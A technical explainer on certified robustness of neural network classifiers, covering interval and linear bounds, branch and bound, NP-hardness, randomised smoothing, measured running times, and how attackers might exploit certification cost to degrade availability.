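# Certified robustness of neural networks and availability attacks that exploit the cost of certification

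## What does a robustness certificate promise, and how does a running system use one?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to a particular input, up to a stated size, would alter a neural network's answer. Researchers developed these proofs to defend against people who doctor inputs to fool a model. Producing a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, and on some inputs the attempt fails. An availability attack aims to make a system slow, expensive to run or unusable, whether or not its answers become wrong. A system that waits for proofs gives attackers new ways to do this, because they can exploit both the extra computation and the failed attempts.

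An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gives a wrong answer. The usual targets are image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes, but Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) also list cases in speech, text, video and malware detection in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST. Some adversarial examples are physical objects. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition, and have put black and white stickers on road signs that a classifier then misread.

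Defences against such inputs have a poor record. Defenders train a model to withstand the attacks known at the time, measure how well it does and publish the results, and then someone finds a stronger attack. *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gives this arms race as the reason for wanting proofs. The arms race continued afterwards, and Vassilev and colleagues cite a single later paper that got around 13 published defences. A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, because the attacker may not have tried hard enough.

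### What the proof covers

A proof about "any small change" has to define small exactly. The perturbation set, written S(x), contains all the changed versions of an input x that the defence must cover. It is usually a ball of radius epsilon around x, meaning every input within distance epsilon of x. For images, the most common distance is the largest change to any single pixel. Each pixel can then change by up to epsilon independently of the others, so the "ball" is really a box. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), also covers balls that limit the straight-line distance or the sum of all the changes. None of these limits quite matches what people care about, which is whether a change is too slight to notice. Raghunathan and colleagues call the pixel-wise limit a proxy, and say that even for this proxy nobody knew how to build an accurate and robust image classifier.

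Write f(x) for the class that the model predicts. A certifier is a program that tries to prove that the prediction stays the same over the whole perturbation set, and the proof is the certificate. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, express this as a function with two values:

C(x) = 1 if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x), and C(x) = 0 otherwise.

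The formula compares the prediction on x′ with the prediction on x, not with the correct answer. A model that classifies an image of a stop sign and every nearby image as a speed limit sign still receives a certificate for that image.

A certifier can cover infinitely many inputs by reasoning about the classifier's scores. A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class, and the prediction holds as long as the margin stays above zero. Certification therefore means finding the lowest margin anywhere in the perturbation set, which is how Li and colleagues define the problem. The certifier doesn't need the exact minimum, because any positive number that provably lies below it is enough to certify the prediction.

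### A worked example

Take an invented model with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two classes, A and B. Its score for A minus its score for B is

g(x) = 2·x1 − x2,

and it predicts A whenever g is positive. At x = (0.5, 0.2), g is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the answer is A with a margin of 0.8.

Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by up to epsilon. Lowering x1 by epsilon reduces the margin by 2 epsilon, and raising x2 by epsilon reduces it by another epsilon. No allowed change reduces the margin more than these two together, so the lowest margin in the perturbation set is 0.8 − 3 epsilon.

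With epsilon = 0.2 this comes to 0.2, which is positive, so the certificate holds. The worst input in the set is (0.3, 0.4), and the model's answer there is still A. With epsilon = 0.3 it comes to −0.1, and no certificate can exist because the set now contains (0.2, 0.5), where g is −0.1 and the answer flips to B. The value reaches zero at epsilon = 0.8 / 3, or about 0.267. This is the certified radius, the largest perturbation size for which a certificate holds at this input.

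The same method works for every linear classifier. The margin falls by at most epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights (here 2 + 1), and Raghunathan and colleagues point out that the attacker can always reach this limit, so the bound is exact in theory. In practice, computers round their numbers, and *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found adversarial examples inside the certified radius even for linear models. Neural networks have many layers of non-linear units and no such formula, so the certifier must either search for the lowest margin or use an estimate that never exceeds it.

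### Why a robust input can go without a certificate

A certifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust, and complete if, given enough time, it can determine whether any given input is robust. The calculation above is both. Li and colleagues note that complete certification of neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. Certifiers that scale to larger networks are therefore mostly sound but incomplete.

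The small model shows how an incomplete certifier can fail. Suppose g is the score for class A, 3·x1, minus the score for class B, x1 + x2. A fast certifier might compute the range of each score separately and issue a certificate only if A's lowest possible score exceeds B's highest. At epsilon = 0.2, the score for A can fall to 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and the score for B can rise to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. Since 0.9 is below 1.1, the certifier returns 0.

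Yet the input is robust at epsilon = 0.2, as the exact calculation showed. The certifier treats the two scores as unrelated, so it combines A's worst case, where x1 is 0.3, with B's, where x1 is 0.7. No single input can have both values. As a result, the certifier can certify the input only up to epsilon = 0.16, when the true limit is about 0.267. Passing ranges through every layer of a network in this way is the incomplete method that takes the least computation, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). More careful methods track some of the links between values, so they are more precise but take longer.

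So a missing certificate is ambiguous, because the input may have an adversarial example nearby or the method may be too loose. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) makes the ambiguity explicit by having the certifier return 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive attempt. The usual way to eliminate inconclusive results, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains, is to put an incomplete method inside branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one until all are settled. But completeness holds only "given enough time", and a live service would set a time limit, so even a complete certifier could return 0 there.

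Some certificates also have a small chance of being wrong. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a certificate from the vote. The certificate is sound only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%.

Papers often say "verification" where others say "certification". *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks built to be easy to certify, uses "certification" when the model itself yields a radius, with no external verification program. In this report, a certifier is any program that tries to produce a certificate, whatever its method.

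### Before deployment and at runtime

In pre-deployment certification, developers run a certifier over a test set before anyone uses the model. The usual result is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that the certifier certifies at a stated radius. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it misclassified 4.2% of the unaltered test images. Their certificate showed that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. The network therefore classifies at least 65% of the images correctly under any such attack. The true figure may be higher, since certified accuracy is only a lower bound.

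This figure is suitable for comparing models, where a slow certifier is only a nuisance because no customer is waiting. It is less useful to an operator than it seems, because the operator cannot tell from it whether the current camera image belongs to the 65%. As Lorenz and colleagues stress, the figure also carries over to deployment only if the inputs there resemble the test set, and an attacker will try to make sure they don't.

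Runtime certification runs the certifier on each input z that the deployed system receives. The system cannot determine whether z is genuine or a doctored version of an original x that it never received. But distance is symmetric, so if z lies within epsilon of x, then x lies within epsilon of z, and a certificate at z guarantees that the model would have given the same answer on x. The certificate therefore shows that a manipulation no larger than epsilon did not change the answer. It does not show that nobody manipulated the input, although Lorenz and colleagues claim this at one point.

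The certifier has to check the ball around z because it cannot see the original input, so it sometimes requires more robustness than necessary. Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* that every defence of this type, complete or incomplete, flags some non-adversarial inputs that the model classifies correctly.

In the pipeline that Lorenz and colleagues describe, the model computes a prediction and the certifier then tries to certify it. If the certifier succeeds, the system returns the prediction. Otherwise, the system abstains, meaning that it withholds the prediction, and passes the input to a fallback. The fallback might be a simpler and more robust model, a set of hand-written rules, a slower and more precise certifier, or a person. It might also be not to proceed, as when a login system refuses access or a self-driving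 car stops.

Sending doubtful inputs to people is already normal practice in security. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) that passes uncertain inputs to human analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The detector relies on the model's own uncertainty rather than certificates, but it handles doubtful inputs in the same way, and people also have to review the other 4,500.

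### Integrity, availability and three ways to lose the latter

Security engineers traditionally want a system to have confidentiality, integrity and availability, and only the last two matter here. Integrity means that the system does its job correctly even under attack, and adversarial examples are attacks on integrity. Availability means that users get timely and reliable access to the service, so a correct answer that arrives too late is a failure of availability.

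A certificate protects integrity. Abstention is what it costs, and the fallback determines who pays. If the abstention rate is a, and the fallback always gives some answer but a worse one, Lorenz and colleagues put the average quality of the system at

(1 − a) × quality of the model + a × quality of the fallback,

which slides towards the fallback's level as a grows. If the fallback is good but expensive, the average cost per input becomes

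cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback.

They estimate that a person takes roughly a thousand times as long as a model to classify an input. Suppose, for illustration, that the model takes 5 milliseconds and a person, who classifies the inputs on which the model abstains, takes 5 seconds. The average time per input is then 55 milliseconds at an abstention rate of 1% and about 2.5 seconds at 50%, nearly all of it human work.

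An attacker can therefore reduce availability by raising *a*. Certification can also reduce availability through the certifier's own running time, which has no separate term in the cost formula. There are three such routes in all.

An attacker can prevent the certifier from producing a certificate, which makes the system abstain and shifts the load to the fallback. Leino and colleagues did this with small changes to the inputs of certified networks. Lorenz and colleagues did it by tampering with training, and they report in the final version of *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2023) that on some models every input carrying their planted pattern triggered the fallback.

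A certifier can take a long time to run, and methods that search for an exact answer take much longer on some inputs than on others. In 2018 Raghunathan and colleagues noted that exact methods could need several hours or more for one example, even on networks with only a few hundred hidden units. Certifiers have improved since, but an input that triggers a long search would still tie up the machine, even if the search ended in a certificate. The energy-latency attacks listed by Vassilev and colleagues are a precedent. They increase the energy use or response time of ordinary, uncertified models, and the attacker only needs to be able to send queries.

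Randomised smoothing runs the model many times on every input. An attacker therefore needs no special inputs or knowledge of the model, and could overload the system by sending many ordinary requests.

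## Why can proving robustness with bounds and search take so long?

The formula for a linear model's lowest margin does not work for a neural network, because a neural network alternates weighted sums with non-linear units. The most common unit is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs max(0, x), meaning x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Its graph consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. If the certifier knew which piece every unit was on, it could treat the whole network as linear and use the formula.

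Many ReLU units are stable, meaning that their input stays positive or stays negative throughout the perturbation set, so the proof has to consider only one case for each. An unstable ReLU has an input that can be positive or negative within the set, so the proof may have to treat both cases. The time a proof takes depends mostly on how the certifier deals with these unstable units.

One unstable unit is enough to show the problem. Let a perturbation move a single number x anywhere between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

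m(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.2.

For positive x this equals 0.5x + 0.2, and for negative x it equals −0.5x + 0.2. Its lowest value is 0.2, at x = 0, so the input is robust, and the certifier has to prove it.

### Interval bounds

The approach that takes the least computation is bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network, as in the two-score example. To find the lower end of a weighted sum, the certifier uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. For the upper end, it does the reverse. A ReLU turns a range from l to u into a range from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

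In the example, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and −0.5x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two lower ends and the constant gives 0 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, which is below zero, so the certifier cannot certify the input. The two lower ends again occur at different inputs. ReLU(x) is 0 only when x is zero or negative, while −0.5x reaches −0.5 only at x = 1.

Such errors grow from layer to layer. The computed upper bound on m is 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7, although m never exceeds 0.7. If m feeds into another ReLU, that unit is stable because its input always lies between 0.2 and 0.7, but the certifier computes a range from −0.3 to 1.7 and has to treat the unit as unstable.

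In return, the method is fast and its running time is predictable. It computes two numbers per unit where a prediction computes one, so it takes about as much arithmetic as two predictions, whatever the input.

### Linear bounds

CROWN and DeepPoly, two closely related methods from 2018 and 2019, track how each quantity depends on the network's input x. They enclose each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z ranges from l to u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line is αz, where α can be any slope between 0 and 1 because αz then never exceeds max(0, z).

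Replacing the ReLU in the example by its lower line gives

m(x) ≥ αx − 0.5x + 0.2 = (α − 0.5)x + 0.2.

For x between −1 and 1, the lowest value of the right-hand side is 0.2 − |α − 0.5|. With α = 0 or α = 1, this is −0.3, no better than the interval bound. With α = 0.5, the two terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.2, which completes the proof.

CROWN and DeepPoly fail here because they choose the slope by a quick rule that compares the sizes of l and u and picks 0 or 1. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how newer certifiers such as α,β-CROWN search for a good slope instead. The search repeats the bound computation for as many steps as the operator allows.

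In a full network, the certifier works backwards from the margin. It replaces each ReLU with its lower line where the weight is positive and its upper line where the weight is negative, until it has an expression that is linear in the input and can be minimized directly over the perturbation set. However, each unit's lines depend on its l and u, so the certifier has to repeat the backward pass for each intermediate layer before it can bound the margin (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026, *FOCUSBRANCH*).

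This makes linear bounds take much more computation than interval bounds. In a network with L layers of n units each, a prediction takes about L × n² multiplications, while bounding every unit takes about L² × n³ / 2. With 4 layers of 256 units, that is roughly 500 times as many. Graphics processors do most of this work in parallel, so the delay is much shorter than the count suggests. The amount of computation also hardly depends on the input. A certifier can skip some work for stable units, but the maximum for a single pass is known in advance.

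Linear bounds can still certify much less robustness than a network has. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compared several incomplete methods with the exact answer on small networks that classify handwritten digits. When the limit was on how much each pixel could change, the best guaranteed radius was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. These networks were not trained with certification in mind, which made the gap larger.

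### Branch and bound

The certifier can also avoid the difficulty by splitting the input range at x = 0 and handling each side separately. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) equals x, so m(x) = 0.5x + 0.2, which is at least 0.2. For x between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) equals 0, so m(x) = −0.5x + 0.2, which is also at least 0.2. The two cases cover every x between −1 and 1, so the split proves the claim without a careful choice of slope.

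The split helps because the certifier can now combine x with −0.5x. Interval arithmetic on the positive half would add the lowest ReLU output (0) to the lowest value of −0.5x (−0.5) and return −0.3 again.

Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for the current problem. If it is positive, this problem is settled.
2. If not, look for an actual counterexample. If there is one, stop, because the input is not robust.
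3. Otherwise choose an unstable ReLU and create two subproblems, one where its input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero.
4. Treat each subproblem in the same way, and issue the certificate when none is left.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through a small case. The bound for the whole problem is −2.1, which is inconclusive, so the certifier splits the problem in two. The halves have bounds of −2 and −1.8, so it splits both again. Of the four resulting parts, two have bounds of 0.4 and are settled. A third has a bound of −0.3 and would need another split. The fourth has a bound of −1.4, and the certifier finds a real counterexample in it. After seven bound computations, the certifier reports that the network violates the requirement.

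The procedure always ends, because a network has finitely many ReLUs. Once every unit is on a known piece, the subproblem is linear and the bound is exact. The certifier can instead split the range of an input, which works well for networks with few inputs. For images, with hundreds or thousands of pixel values, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* splits ReLUs because this is more effective.

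The total time is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the time to compute one bound. The time for one bound depends mostly on the network's architecture, but the number of subproblems depends on the input. With the same network, one image can need a single subproblem while another of the same size needs a million.

### How k units can mean 2^k cases

Now let a perturbation move k numbers independently, each between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

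M = 0.2 + the sum over all i of (ReLU(xᵢ) − 0.5xᵢ).

The true minimum is still 0.2. A certifier that uses slopes of 0 or 1 loses 0.5 on each unit it has not split, so with j unsplit units its bound is 0.2 − 0.5j. A single unsplit unit makes the bound negative, at −0.3, so the certifier has to split all k units along every path. Splitting each unit doubles the number of cases, which gives 2^k cases.

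With k = 10 there are 1,024 final cases, with k = 20 about a million, and with k = 30 about a billion. If each case takes a thousandth of a second, the three proofs take about one second, 17 minutes and 12 days.

A certifier that used slope 0.5 would prove the same claim immediately for any k, so the explosion comes from loose bounds rather than the number of units itself. But no quick rule for choosing lines is exact for every deep network, where the output of one unstable unit feeds into the range of another. Tighter bounds take longer to compute but need fewer splits, so certifiers have to balance bounding time against the number of splits.

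### What the hardness result implies

Deciding whether a perturbation set contains an adversarial example for a ReLU network is NP-complete. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed example, but finding one or proving that none exists can be hard.

Proving robustness with bounds and search can take so long because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles such as 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. In 3-SAT, each clause joins three yes/no variables, or their negations, with "or", and the task is to decide whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a set of 100 test networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

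A 3-SAT formula can be encoded as a ReLU network in which each input stands for one variable and can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. One unit checks each clause by computing ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's three terms. The result is 1 when all three terms are false and 0 when at least one is true. Two more units per variable produce a penalty unless the variable is exactly 0 or 1. The network then has an input that meets the stated conditions exactly when the formula has a solution, so a certifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on every 3-SAT formula. Most computer scientists believe that no program can be fast on every 3-SAT formula.

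This result concerns the worst case as problems grow, where each problem includes both the network and the input. In a deployed system, the network is fixed and only the input varies. The result does not predict how long certification will take for a particular photograph on that network, and the first bound may well settle it. It also does not show that slow inputs are common, or that an attacker could turn a given photograph into one with a small change. Whether attackers can do this has to be tested by experiment.

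If the common belief is right, the result rules out a certifier that can settle every question about every ReLU network in a time that grows only moderately with the network's size. This is why certifiers run with time limits, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* describes as routine for large models.

### Same architecture, 39 times slower

In 2017 Tjeng and colleagues showed how far running times can differ in practice. They turned certification into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable ReLU with input x, output y and a range from l to u, they add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four conditions:

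y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

The conditions force y = 0 when a = 0 and y = x when a = 1. A stable unit needs no such variable. A standard solver then uses a form of branch and bound to search over the values of the variables. The time limit was 1,200 seconds per image on eight processor cores.

Tjeng and colleagues tested several networks on handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1.

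| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.52 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 135.74 s |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46.33 s |
| Two layers of 200 units, adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 3.69 s |
| One layer of 500 units, certified training | 500 | 298 | 312.43 s |

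The two small convolutional networks differ only in how they were trained. Adversarial training uses adversarial examples, while certified training also lowers a provable upper bound on the worst-case error. The adversarially trained network took 39 times as long to verify per image and had four and a half times as many unstable units. Network size was a poor guide to verification time, as the network with 500 units took almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064.

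The number of unstable units is a better guide, but only a rough one. With 121 of them there are 2^121 combinations, about 3 × 10^36, which is too many for any computer to check in 3.52 seconds. On this network the solver visited an average of 1.91 nodes in its search tree, and it visited none on at least half the images. It spent 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds computing bounds. The number of unstable units is an upper limit on the splits along any path, and good bounds can keep the search far below that limit. Tjeng and colleagues also found that solving took longer when the certifier could rule out fewer of the wrong classes in advance. On average, it ruled out 6.6 of the nine for the faster of the two matching networks and 3.1 for the slower one.

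The certifier's design also affects the running time. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced the exact ranges in their four conditions with symmetric ones, which several earlier tools used, the mean time on the fastest network rose from 3.52 to 4,598 seconds.

Even with the better design, the solver ran out of time on about 3% of the test images for the adversarially trained network. For the network with 500 units, Raghunathan and colleagues had proved an error limit of 35%. Tjeng and colleagues lowered that limit to 30.8% and found adversarial examples for 14.4% of the images, but left 16% undecided. The earlier incomplete method had already certified 372 of the images on which their complete method ran out of time.

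### How far exact methods reach in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs certifiers on standard problems, using equally priced cloud computers. The 2026 edition had 3,618 problems. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds on graphics processors with branch and bound, came first. A certifier that two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant came second. A deliberately simple entry that looks for counterexamples and computes linear bounds, but never splits a problem into smaller ones, came ninth of 13, ahead of four more elaborate tools.

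Whoever proposes a set of problems also sets its time limits, which should normally add up to at most six hours. In the main track, the limits average about 140 seconds per problem. Each problem gets 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers and 100 seconds for image classifiers on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small colour photographs. A correct answer earns the same points whether it arrives after one second or just before the limit, so the ranking measures how many problems a certifier can settle and is of little use to an operator who needs quick answers.

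The networks range from about a hundred parameters (the adjustable weights) to 138 million. Size is again misleading, because the largest network, an image classifier called VGG16, has only 18 problems, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, where every pixel can change, have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The two vision transformers, built on the architecture behind most current large models, have only about 70,000. Their developers reduced the number of layers to make certification feasible, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Their certification problems limit the change to each pixel to 1/255.

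Two papers from 2026 report what share of problems α,β-CROWN settles by finding either a certificate or a counterexample. Ren and colleagues ran it on ordinary processors. Davis, Zhou and colleagues, in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, ran it on a high-end graphics processor and 96 processor cores.

| Source | Network | Time limit | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
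| Ren and colleagues | MNIST, 512 ReLUs | 1,000 s | 100 | 93 |
| Ren and colleagues | MNIST, 1,024 ReLUs | 1,000 s | 100 | 53 |
| Ren and colleagues | CIFAR-10, three convolutional networks | 1,000 s | 300 | 225 |
| Davis and colleagues | CIFAR-10, residual network | 360 s | 72 | 59 |
| Davis and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 360 s | 200 | 112 |
| Davis and colleagues | TinyImageNet | 360 s | 200 | 129 |

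Doubling the MNIST network from two layers of 256 units to four cut the share from 93% to 53%. In the CIFAR-100 test, the 112 settled problems took an average of 19.5 seconds, while each of the other 88 used up its full six minutes. About 94% of the total computing time therefore went to problems that ended without an answer. (Davis and colleagues give their CIFAR and TinyImageNet networks 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, several times the competition's figures for sets with similar names, so the networks may not be the same.)

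These shares do not predict how a certifier would do on ordinary traffic, because researchers choose hard problems. The competition's CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets, for example, leave out images that a plain linear bound can certify. Ladner and colleagues also describe a test closer to normal use, with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a network trained for certification. The network classified 83.5% of the unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% at a radius of 2/255. α,β-CROWN found no answer within 1,000 seconds on 658 images (6.6%), and those images alone took more than seven days of machine time.

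Other perturbation sets can also create a huge number of cases to check. If an attacker can change any five pixels of a 28 × 28 image by any amount, there are about 2.4 × 10^12 sets of pixels to consider. Deng and colleagues use branch and bound over groups of pixels, so that one bound can cover many sets. On fully connected networks, they certified 87% of the candidate images, compared with 43% for the strongest earlier method. Their method took 75 seconds on average.

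### What better search gains

Since the number of subproblems drives the running time, much current work tries to choose splits better. The usual rule in α,β-CROWN tries each promising split one level deep. Davis and colleagues look two levels deep for the first few splits, where a bad choice does the most damage because the certifier repeats it in every branch below. In one version of their method, they count how many other units each half of a split makes stable, and favor splits with balanced counts. A split that makes five units stable in each half scores 2.3, while one that makes nine stable in one half and one in the other scores 0.8.

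In α,β-CROWN, extra planning sped up the problems that needed a full search by 15% to 24% on average, but it settled only two more of the 1,072 problems. In Marabou, an older certifier that runs on CPUs, it raised the number settled from 30 to 47 of 235 on one difficult set and barely changed it on most of the others. The planning saves time only when the search is long. It cut the time for one hard problem from 538 seconds to 66, but raised the time for an easy one from 0.2 seconds to 2.5.

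Ren and colleagues save time by skipping depths in the search. Along any path of splits, the bound usually rises from negative to positive, and the certifier needs to find the depth where it crosses zero. Standard branch and bound checks every depth in turn, while their method estimates the crossing point, checks there next, and corrects the estimate if necessary. For example, if the bound is −3 at the start and −2 after two splits, it should reach zero after about six. Average times fell by 17% to 29%, although the worst cases became up to 17% slower, and the number of settled problems rose from 371 to 385 of 500.

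Savings of this size do little to offset exponential growth. In the example with k units, each additional unit doubles the work, so a 29% saving offsets about half a unit, and even the eightfold gain on Davis and colleagues' hard problem offsets only three units.

The largest reported speed-ups come from finding counterexamples sooner. Zhang and colleagues first explore the subproblems that look most likely to contain a counterexample, and report speed-ups of up to 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10. These are mostly on inputs that turn out not to be robust, because a single counterexample ends the search, while certifying an input requires settling every subproblem regardless of order. When Ren and colleagues ran this method on their 500 problems, it found 44 counterexamples, compared with 7 for α,β-CROWN, but produced only 284 certificates, compared with 364 for α,β-CROWN.

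## Why does randomised smoothing need thousands of model runs per input?

Randomised smoothing bases its certificate on a vote among the model's predictions for noisy copies of the input, so it doesn't search through the network's units. Because the certifier only needs to run the model, the method works on networks far too large for bounds and search. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the formula that most later work uses, and noted that no other certified defence had yet worked on full-resolution ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

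### The smoothed classifier

Call the ordinary model the base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return once noise is added to the input:

g(x) = the class c for which the probability that f(x + noise) = c is highest.

The noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve) and changes each pixel independently, with standard deviation σ. The operator chooses a single σ in advance for all inputs. The certificate applies only to g, so the system has to return g's answers rather than f's, and each answer takes many model runs even without a certificate.

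Smoothing makes a classifier harder to fool because a small change to x only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the share of copies in each class can't change much. If p is the probability that f returns the top class on a noisy copy, and p is above one half, the certified radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function. A fraction p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1 at p = 0.841 and about 2 at p = 0.977. The radius measures straight-line distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel completely, or 1,000 pixels by 8 of their 255 levels each.

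Cohen and colleagues derive the formula by finding the worst possible base classifier. Suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance d. Among all classifiers that return class A on a fraction p of the noisy copies, the one whose class A share falls most has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. That boundary starts Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the input, and the move brings the input d/σ standard deviations closer to it. Class A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). A certifier that knows only p about the model cannot guarantee a larger radius.

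### The standard certification procedure

No formula gives p for a neural network, so the certifier has to estimate it from a limited number of noisy copies. An estimate can be too high by luck, and the radius would then be too large. The certifier therefore uses a lower bound on p that is wrong with a probability of at most α, usually 0.001. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the procedure worked as follows:

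1. Run the model on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run the model on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Find the smallest p at which a count this high would still occur with probability α. This is the lower bound.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

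The second batch has to be new because the first batch favors whichever class happened to do well in it.

The share of votes a candidate class needs to avoid abstention falls as the number of votes grows, from 66% of 100 votes to about 50.5% of 100,000. In runtime certification, the operator usually wants protection up to a stated radius r, so the system would also have to abstain whenever the certified radius is smaller than r. A larger radius requires a larger vote share, which takes many more runs to prove.

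Suppose 99% of the noisy copies get the same answer. With 99 votes out of 100, the lower bound on p is 0.911 and the radius is 1.35σ. The radius rises to 1.98σ with 990 votes out of 1,000, and to 2.29σ with 99,000 out of 100,000. If p were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 2.33σ. Going from 1,000 runs to 100,000 therefore adds about 0.3σ.

Where the votes are more divided, extra runs help even less, and a better model helps more. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) gives an example starting with one network and 1,000 noisy copies of the input. Using 50 times as many copies raised the expected radius by 28%. For the same number of model runs, averaging 50 networks raised it by 191%, because the averaged model gave more consistent answers.

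### The price of a large radius

The number of runs matters most for the inputs that the model finds easiest. Suppose all n noisy copies get the same answer. If the true probability were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ. The lower bound is the value at which pⁿ = α, so it equals α^(1/n), and the radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

No input can get a larger radius from n runs with this bound. With α = 0.001 the limits are:

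| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Each tenfold increase in runs adds less to the certified radius than the one before. A radius of 1σ takes at least 40 runs, 2σ about 300, 3σ about 5,100, 4σ about 218,000 and 5σ about 24 million. (Cohen and colleagues round the figure for 4σ to 100,000, but their formula gives about twice that.) The number of runs grows this fast because, even if all n runs agree, we can only conclude that other answers make up less than about 7/n of the total, while the tail of a bell curve shrinks extremely fast. Going from 4σ to 5σ requires showing that other answers are about 110 times rarer.

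An operator could try to avoid this by raising σ, since the radius grows in proportion to it, but more noise hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues correctly classified 67% of the unaltered images at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

Lowering the chance of error, α, takes far fewer extra runs than certifying a larger radius. *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on a rival kind of certified network, argues that even an error rate below 0.1% rules out smoothing where security is critical, and that lowering the rate takes significantly more runs. It does take more, but the increase is easy to overstate. With unanimous votes, the number of runs is proportional to the logarithm of 1/α, so cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α.

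A better statistical bound doesn't help much either. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, showed that the usual lower bound is too cautious, especially when votes are nearly unanimous, and replaced it with one that includes a random draw and has an error rate of exactly α. With 100 unanimous votes, a median draw raises the certified radius from 1.50σ to 1.55σ.

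### Measured running times

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified each input by running the network on 100,000 noisy copies of it, using an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. This took 15 seconds for each small CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network, and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image with a 50-layer network. In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2022), Chen, Li and colleagues report taking 962 minutes to certify 500 ImageNet images on the same type of card, or about 115 seconds each.

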